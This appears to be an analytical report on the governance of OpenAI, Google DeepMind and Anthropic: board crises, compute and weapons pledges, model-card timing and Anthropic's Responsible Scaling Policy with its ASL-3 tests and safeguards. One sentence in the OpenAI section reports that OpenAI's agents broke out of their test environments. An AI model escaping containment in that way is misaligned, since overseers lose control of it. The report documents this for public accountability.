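On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Four of its six members voted him out: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of CSET. The other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned that day. The board said in a statement, without giving examples, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work.

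The board was entitled to dismiss Altman without the consent of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which learned of the decision shortly before the public did. But within three days Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. Sutskever also signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Investors considered suing the board too, according to a Reuters report cited in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI staff and nonprofit lawyers.

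By 22 November OpenAI had announced an agreement for Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. In concessions to the old directors, Altman returned without his board seat at first and agreed to an independent investigation.

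The law firm WilmerHale carried out that investigation, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Altman then rejoined the board.

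In a podcast that May, Toner said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. She also said he had tried to get her off the board by lying to other directors. At the time, she had just co-written *Decoding Intentions*, the CSET study of costly signals, which compared OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's restraint. Altman said he disagreed significantly with her recollection.

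Sutskever gave more detail in October 2025, when he testified under oath for Musk's lawsuit. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he conceded that he had relied too much on second-hand accounts. He also testified that over the weekend after the dismissal the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge, which he opposed.

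The directors' complaint was that Altman misled them, and there is little support for the popular story that they dismissed him over a dangerous model. Their complaint still bears on safety, because a part-time board can't judge whether a model is safe to release without accurate information from the chief executive. On this reading, WilmerHale's finding and Toner's account are compatible, though they suggest very different views of how serious the problem was.

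According to the staff letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This follows quite directly from the Charter, though many employees found it outrageous. Under the Charter, the mission is fulfilled if somebody else brings about safe AGI. In 2019 OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if investors received nothing. Hardly anyone at the company wanted a merger with Anthropic, which would have been the closest OpenAI had come to carrying out that promise.

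Employees had money at stake. OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Many also admired Altman, and the board never gave them a reason for firing him that they could assess. Nobody can tell how many would have signed if the directors had published Sutskever's evidence on the first day, or if there had been no share sale.

Microsoft's offer limited what the board could achieve by keeping Altman out of OpenAI. The directors could refuse to take him back, but they could not stop the staff from leaving to build much the same technology at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would oversee them. Even a director who cared only about the mission would then have had a good reason to let Altman return. A mission board has this problem whenever the organisation's main assets are people who can leave and a wealthy investor is ready to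 hire them.

### One-fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company made an unusually measurable promise to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over the four years. Every research group at a frontier lab wants more computing power, so the promise looked like a substantial sacrifice.

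The promise was also vaguer than it looked. The
 words "to date" fixed the amount at a fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips then and doubled its supply every year, the promised 20,000 would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. The announcement did not say whether the team would have all 20,000 throughout or whether the company could spread them over four years, which might give the team an average of only 5,000 at a time.

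About half a dozen people told Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* in May 2024 that the team had received far less computing power than any of the generous readings of OpenAI's pledge implied, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. OpenAI has never published figures that would confirm or refute their account.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in the middle of that month, the same week OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and the company dissolved the team. Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He thought the company should put much more of its effort into security,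 monitoring, preparedness and alignment.

Leike was one of the two people responsible for spending the promised resources, so he is a very good witness on this subject. He also had an interest in the matter, since any team leader would like a bigger budget, and he joined Anthropic less than two weeks later. But Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". The company said that spreading the team's members across its other research groups would help it meet its safety goals.

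Altman repeated the figure that summer, after US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour it. He wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This is easier to keep than the original promise, although it sounds bigger, because "safety efforts" could include the filters and testing that any company needs before it sells a chatbot. The superalignment team worked on a specific long-term problem.

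### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a second reorganisation. It said it needed far more capital than it had expected and that investors wanted conventional shares at this scale. The company would become a public benefit corporation and run its own business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health, education and science. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

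OpenAI had helped create this pressure. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* cites reports that investors in OpenAI's last two funding rounds could reclaim $26.6 billion if the company did not end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines. If the reports are right, OpenAI's leaders had taken money on the condition that they weaken the mission's legal protection, and then cited the investors' needs as the reason to do it.

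The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities. After they objected, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control but that the profit caps would still be abolished. Altman said the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a field with many strong companies. This is an odd argument for removing a cap of 100 times the investment, since nobody would expect to reach it in a crowded field. It works better for the later single-digit caps, which an investor might reach without the company dominating the field.

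The attorneys general let the new structure go ahead in October 2025. California's Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose it in court, having secured concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets. Not For Private Gain compared the outcome with what came before:

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the company | Only a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and can block releases on safety grounds |
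| If mission and profit conflict | Mission comes first | Directors balance them at best | Mission comes first on safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's financial share | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Control of AGI itself | Nonprofit governs it | No provision | No separate provision |

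The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company is OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of the company at closing, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held 47%. The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The valuation of the foundation's stake implied that the company was worth $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would make it worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that the warrant rewards the foundation for favouring speed over caution.

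The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year. Because the foundation holds 26% of the shares, about nine-tenths of the rest would have to vote for a removal it opposed. Removal becomes easier if the company sells more stock and the foundation's stake shrinks.

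The agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) sets out 21 representations and conditions, and Delaware's are broadly similar. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. The company must publish the Charter and report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission. It must also give California 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to any change in the mission or any loss of its control over the company.

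The conditions also make OpenAI's removal of "safely" from its tax return look less important, because California and Delaware do not enforce that wording. California's agreement takes the mission from the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Delaware still described the mission in 2025 as including "safe development and distribution".

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. He leaves out that the nonprofit's directors tried to do so in November 2023 and failed. The present directors are less likely to try, because nearly all of them sit on both boards and so are supposed to supervise, for the foundation, decisions they made for the company. California requires annual training on these duties, which seems a modest remedy.

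The assist clause survived only in part. Delaware made the company adopt the Charter as the principles it would use to carry out the mission, which an attorney for the state called a key concession. However, *Not For Private Gain* points out that the clause is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to appear to be legally binding.

The company gave up some freedom to get this deal but still raised money, and by June 2026 investors valued it at $852 billion. They were evidently willing to buy its shares even though a nonprofit appoints its directors, so the December 2024 plan had offered them more than they needed.

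### Musk's lawsuit and the changes of 2026

Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman, Brockman and the company of betraying the charitable purpose for which he had given money. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts the amount at about $38 million. He asked the court to remove Altman and undo the conversion. OpenAI replied that he was trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

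The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. On 18 May a nine-person jury deliberated for about two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

OpenAI won, but the court did not decide whether it had broken its promises. The jury did not rule on the merits of the complaint about its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also never reached whether Microsoft had helped in a breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business. The testimony and documents made public in the case may be its most useful result.

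Three weeks before the verdict, Altman published a new statement of the company's principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which kept the mission's wording but left out the assist clause. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the 2018 promise because it covers a joint delay by several labs, but vaguer because it specifies no trigger and does not commit OpenAI to stop competing. Altman promised to be transparent about changes to the company's principles but did not explain why he left out the assist clause.

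Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That may well be how the company now thinks, but the documents don't establish it. The Charter, including the clause on stepping aside, was still on OpenAI's website that June, and the agreements with both states still refer to it.

In June OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that the company had not decided when to list, because some things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company. An analyst told him that OpenAI was losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic and had few other sources for the capital it needed. A listing would not remove the foundation's special shares, but it would bring in many new investors who had never agreed to treat their money as a donation.

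Paul Christiano, one of the best-known AI safety researchers, joined the foundation's board and its safety committee in September. While working at OpenAI, he had helped develop the standard method of training models from human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could do a lot to reduce it, and he asked outsiders to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

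If OpenAI were concerned only with its image, appointing someone who kept such estimates private would have been safer. The appointment also added expertise that Not For Private Gain had called for a year earlier. But the appointee is one member of a committee that works mostly in private. Dmytro Syzov (2026), reporting on the appointment for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, noted that Kolter had made no public comment on recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, though the committee may have acted on them privately.

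### Applying the four questions

| Decision | What did OpenAI give up? | Who could enforce it? | Would an ordinary company do it? | Did it last? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promise to assist a safer rival, 2018 | Nothing yet | OpenAI alone at first; the states have some leverage now | No | Still published, never used |
| Cap on profits, 2019 | Some appeal to investors | The nonprofit's board | No | Six years |
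| Dismissal of Altman, 2023 | Its chief executive and almost its whole staff | The nonprofit's board | Perhaps, if directors thought he misled them | Five days |
| 20% of computing power, 2023 | Apparently far less than it promised | Nobody | Not for research this long-term | The team lasted ten months |
| Safety conditions, 2025 | Some of its owners' control | Two attorneys general | No | In force |

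OpenAI's mission clearly affected how it was organised. No ordinary start-up would have capped its investors' profits or let directors without shares dismiss its chief executive. The evidence that the mission affected decisions requiring a commercial sacrifice is much weaker. The profit cap and the assist clause required little sacrifice while the conditions that would trigger them were remote, and OpenAI abolished the cap once investors might plausibly reach it. The computing pledge required resources from the first day, and OpenAI seems not to have provided most of the computing power it promised.

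The 2025 conditions are harder to classify. OpenAI did not volunteer most of them, so they are weak evidence of its leaders' motives. They might also benefit those leaders. In early 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk, and founders of ordinary companies often use such rights to protect their own positions.

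The attorneys general could intervene only because OpenAI's founders had set it up as a charity ten years earlier. If they had founded an ordinary company with the same mission statement, Altman and his investors could have rewritten it in 2024 without asking anybody. Unlike the Charter and the computing pledge, the charity's legal form still constrained the company after its leaders proposed to remove that constraint.

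## Google DeepMind: seeking independence inside a large company

DeepMind was an ordinary British company when Google bought it in January 2014, and it never had the legal protection that OpenAI got from being a charity. Its founders tried to protect the mission by attaching conditions to the sale.

### The terms of the sale

Press reports put the price at between $400 million and $650 million. About a year later, Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy that Google had agreed not to use any technology from DeepMind for military or intelligence purposes. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board. Facebook had also been bidding for DeepMind. In *Supremacy*, her 2024 book about DeepMind and OpenAI, Parmy Olson writes that Facebook offered more money but would not accept such a board. If she is right, the founders accepted less money in return for oversight.

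Neither company published the agreement. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, the philosophers Lin and Selinger (2014) wondered whether DeepMind wanted the board as a basic precaution or as a last attempt to save humanity from extinction. They also pointed out that Google had bought seven robotics companies in one month, including one with American military contracts.

In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine from The Economist, that the agreement gave the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. On paper, the board had great power over what might become Google's most valuable technology. But the provision, like OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival, applied only to a distant event and required nothing of Google until then.

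The board seems to have met only once. According to Olson, the meeting took place in 2015 at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, the same year Musk co-founded OpenAI. The Guardian repeatedly asked for details of the board, but DeepMind declined to comment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended this silence, telling the newspaper that a body concerned with long-term issues should be set up well rather than quickly. He added that he couldn't think of another small group that had set up a mechanism like this when a large company bought it.

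Bostrom was probably right that the arrangement was unusual, but it was very hard to enforce. After the sale, Google owned DeepMind and employed its founders. A subsidiary is unlikely to sue its owner, so the founders' only real threat was to resign.

DeepMind's handling of patients' data was an early test of how well it could keep its own promises. The company made an app called Streams for British hospitals and repeatedly promised never to share data with Google. In 2018 it announced that Google would take over the app. MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears* described this as an apparent weakening of the promise. The move shows that DeepMind could not guarantee who would run its products. It does not show that Google misused any data, and the hospitals still had contracts that limited what Google could do with it.

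### The bid for a separate legal structure

DeepMind's leaders spent several years trying to get a stronger arrangement. Olson, then a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*, revealed the attempt in May 2021, after it had failed. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises her report. The options included a partial spin-out, which would have made DeepMind a separate company partly owned by Google, and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. In Britain this is often a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders and usually keeps any profit for its stated purpose.

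Olson reported that the founders did not think a single corporation should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. In 2017 they told staff at a retreat in Scotland that DeepMind would become a "global interest company". No such legal category existed, so the lawyers would have had to build one from contracts and company articles.

Money was the main weakness in their position. DeepMind lost roughly £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. DeepMind reported its first profit for 2020, but its revenue came from work for other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. An independent DeepMind would have needed either Google to keep paying for research that Google no longer controlled, or other investors, who would have had their own demands.

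Hassabis may have looked for a third source. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) summarizes an interview with the journalist Sebastian Mallaby about his 2026 biography of Hassabis. According to the summary, Hassabis secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind and hoped to beat the one run by the mathematician Jim Simons. Successful trading would have made the lab less dependent on its owner, though that may not have been the main purpose. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to CFR, the American think tank where Mallaby works. His book is therefore a good source on what Hassabis intended, but a less independent one on whether his plans were realistic.

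Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021. Its reasons are largely a matter of inference, but it had funded DeepMind for seven years and AI was becoming central to its products, so it had a lot to lose by giving up control. Singh also reports that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would now review DeepMind's work, although the founders had asked in 2014 for oversight of Google.

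### The merger with Google Brain

For some years DeepMind got much of what it wanted from Google without legal independence. According to Sifted, the lab operated largely on its own, with Google's money and hardware and the freedom to choose its research. In 2022 it built a chatbot called Sparrow but did not release it to the public.

OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. In April 2023 Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge. The new unit, Google DeepMind, had to build the Gemini models for Google's products. Mallaby says that Hassabis organised the work into "strike teams", a method he had learned making video games, in which researchers left their separate projects to work on shared code towards a defined result.

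The merger gave Hassabis more computing power and staff, and arguably more influence over how Google developed AI. He also became responsible for keeping up with OpenAI. At Davos in January 2026, he called the lab the "engine room of Google" and said it was getting used to shipping models "more and more quickly", according to the transcript *Google's Demis Hassabis, Anthropic's Dario Amodei debate*.

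He gave up the chief executive's job that August and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over its daily work, reporting to Pichai. In messages to staff that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis both said the change would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of AGI. Pichai also wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work". In Semafor's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, a Google executive said the change would help speed up AI development.

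In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the lab was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The engineers were anonymous and worked in a lab with low morale, but it is a matter of record that DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive.

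Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to co-found a public benefit corporation. He told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company gave his team room to make decisions that might not be in its purest financial interests (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Dean left to get a freedom similar to what DeepMind's founders had wanted, though Alphabet is an investor in his company and will supply its computing power.

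### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

In June 2018, four years after buying DeepMind, Google published company-wide AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The principles followed protests by thousands of employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google said it would continue other work with armed forces, in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

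Google removed the list in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained why in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. In the revised principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

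The argument about democracies is serious. Someone who opposed all military AI in 2014 could reasonably have changed their mind after Russia invaded Ukraine. But the argument supports a narrower change than the one Google made. Google could have made an exception for defending democratic countries, which was its stated reason, and still kept its promise not to help with surveillance that breaks international norms. A general commitment to human rights is less useful to an employee who wants to object to a particular contract, because it leaves much more room for dispute.

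The change also had a commercial benefit. Google was competing for government customers with OpenAI, which had dropped its own blanket ban on military uses in January 2024. Nolan reports that in April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

By then the separate promise from 2014 had become very difficult to apply. While DeepMind was a research lab with its own projects, Google could in principle have kept DeepMind's technology away from the military. After the merger, DeepMind's main technology was Gemini, which Google sells widely, so barring military use of DeepMind's work would have meant barring military use of Google's main AI product.

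### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

A model card is a document that describes what a model can do, its limits and how its developer tested it. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on its significant new models, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 it promised to be open about how it managed severe risks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model, reached the public before any such document did:

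| Date in 2025 | What Google did | Days since first public access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 March | Opened the model to paying users and developers as an "experimental" release | 0 |
| 16 April | Published a short model card | 22 |
| 28 April | Published a fuller card | 34 |
| 17 June | Declared the model generally available | 84 |

Google's defence was that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available. The first card came out two months before general availability, but critics considered it three weeks late, and it left out the results of tests under Google's own frontier safety framework. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied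 that it was meeting its public commitments.

The critics had the better argument about timing. Google gave the model to free users of its app within days of the launch, and an experimental label doesn't make a model less useful to someone planning a cyberattack. Their claim that Google had clearly breached the Seoul promise was weaker, because the promise sets no deadline for publishing anything. There is also no evidence that the delay hurt anyone. Google later reported that the model had not reached any of the framework's critical levels, although it had crossed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. This information would have helped outsiders decide whether to use the model.

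Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when it published a model card at launch and a separate report on tests for dangerous capabilities. The Gemini 4 models of autumn 2026 have made the definition of a release more important. According to the testing company Artificial Analysis, Google put out four models in the seven weeks to 18 November. Artificial Analysis ranked one of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, first while only selected users had access to it. Under the reasoning Google gave in 2025, such a limited release would not need a model card.

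### What Hassabis says about his motives and about slowing down

In July 2026, a few weeks before he changed jobs, Hassabis published the essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He writes that he has worked on AGI all his life because he believes it could be one of the most beneficial technologies ever invented, if people build and deploy it responsibly. He thinks the technical risks are manageable "only if we give ourselves the time and space" to get the next step right, and that the field is not doing this. He describes developers as "locked in" a commercial and geopolitical race.

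Hassabis proposes an American standards body, funded mostly by the industry and overseen by the federal government. It would be modeled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Labs would at first volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he told Axios that he wanted the body running within months and that the heads of the other major labs broadly agreed.

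*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the essay implies much more danger and urgency than the proposal reflects. It quotes Eli Tyre, who asks whether a lab could avoid the review by keeping a model internal and using it to build more powerful ones. This gap is significant because Hassabis names self-improving systems among the risks. The essay also treats model cards only as a best practice that the body would encourage, so the proposal might not have changed what happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

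Hassabis has been fairly consistent about wanting a collective slowdown. When Amodei proposed slowing down that September, Hassabis said the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Anca Dragan, Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment, had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a staff statement asking for the tools to make a collective slowdown possible. But Hassabis wants a slowdown that would bind every leading lab, and he no longer runs the lab he founded. Its current head reports to Pichai, who wants to accelerate.

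### What the decisions cost and who could enforce them

The 2014 terms are good evidence about DeepMind's founders. An ordinary start-up would not have asked its buyer for an ethics board, and if Olson is right about Facebook, the founders turned down a higher price to get one. The terms are weak evidence about Google, which gave up little by accepting them and faced no outside body that could enforce them. Google gave up somewhat more with its 2018 pledge, since it let the Maven contract lapse, but the pledge followed a staff revolt that an ordinary employer might also have tried to calm. The pledge lasted less than seven years, and no one outside the company could prevent its removal.

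The late model card involved much less money, so expense is a less plausible explanation for it. Google said it had already done the safety testing, so publishing a summary on the first day would have required some staff time and perhaps a short delay. Google skipped that step while it was hurrying to catch up. Its longer delays in 2026 should not count in its favour either, because the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed Gemini 3.5 Pro's several missed release dates on a failure to prioritise coding, not on caution.

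In July 2021, three months after the talks on independence ended, DeepMind began publishing AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes in a free database that anyone could use, including drug companies that would probably have paid for them. Google's money made this easier, and an independent DeepMind that needed revenue might have charged for access. Later that year Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that Hassabis also leads. When DeepMind and Isomorphic released AlphaFold 3 in 2024, they did not allow outsiders to use it commercially.

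## Anthropic's pledge to pause if safeguards lag, and its revision

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever it lacked the safeguards to handle them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which described the new policy to the British government, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect". Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Outsiders can compare the promise with what the company did because Anthropic tied it to tests that it ran every few months, whereas OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival depended on a remote event.

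### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) based its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A chess program was ASL-1. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was ASL-2 because it could give some information about biological weapons, but not reliably enough to be much use. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it completed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

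Each level had two groups of safeguards. Containment measures mainly protected a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model at that level. Deployment measures had to be ready before customers or staff used the model. ASL-3 required security that would probably stop criminals from stealing the weights. It also required world-class experts to spend dozens of hours trying to get dangerous help from the model and fail. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling", delay the release, or both.

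Anthropic planned to test a model every three months and whenever its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed for the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. If that danger point were 60 units, for example, the tests should trigger at 10. If the model didn't trigger them at 9, the next test would come at 36, and Anthropic could still stop well before 60.

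If a test triggered and the containment measures were missing, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. It could continue if it found that the test was too cautious, wrote a better one, and updated the policy. Otherwise it had to wait until the containment measures were in place. If the model was already past the danger point, the company had to lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

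Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. The board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, before amending the policy, but did not need the trustees' consent.

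### From a test result to the ASL-3 protections

Anthropic first applied the higher level in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), then in force, set the relevant threshold as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

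In one test, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the first group an average score of 25% and the second 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would mean the risk was still acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk.

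Opus 4's ratio was therefore below the lower threshold. But each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, and if the first group's true score had been 20%, the ratio would have been above 3. Other results conflicted. On one of two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of ASL-3 capability. But it beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and short of the 27 that would have caused concern.

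Anthropic decided that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections for Opus 4. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, were responsible for this decision and then had to inform the board and the trustees. Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May with ASL-3 protections, which it described as a precaution because it had still not established that the model needed them.

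Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main new safeguard, a set of classifiers. These are separate language models that read what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. They increase the computation needed to answer and sometimes block innocent questions. Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls in place, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. If the weights took up a terabyte and the limit were 10 gigabytes an hour, a thief would need about four days to copy them and would probably be noticed.

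No pause was necessary, because the safeguards were ready. Anthropic had been preparing them since 2023. After it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it decided to apply them to its next top model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them.

Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it stopped requiring protection against theft of the weights by "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, accused the company of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". Anthropic explained that an amateur would more likely get dangerous help by tricking a public model than by using a stolen one, and that few employees were capable of such a theft. This is a reasonable argument about biological weapons,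 but nothing in it was new in May 2025, and Anthropic acted on it only when it was about to apply the standard for the first time.

### Changes between versions

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pledge to pause; ASL-2 and ASL-3 defined |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; a general case for safety instead of tests fixed in advance; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; self-copying no longer triggers ASL-3 |
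| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two; promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pledge to pause dropped; Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified; Anthropic states that it may still choose to pause |
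| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trustees can request outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Fully unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff; AI research threshold revised again |

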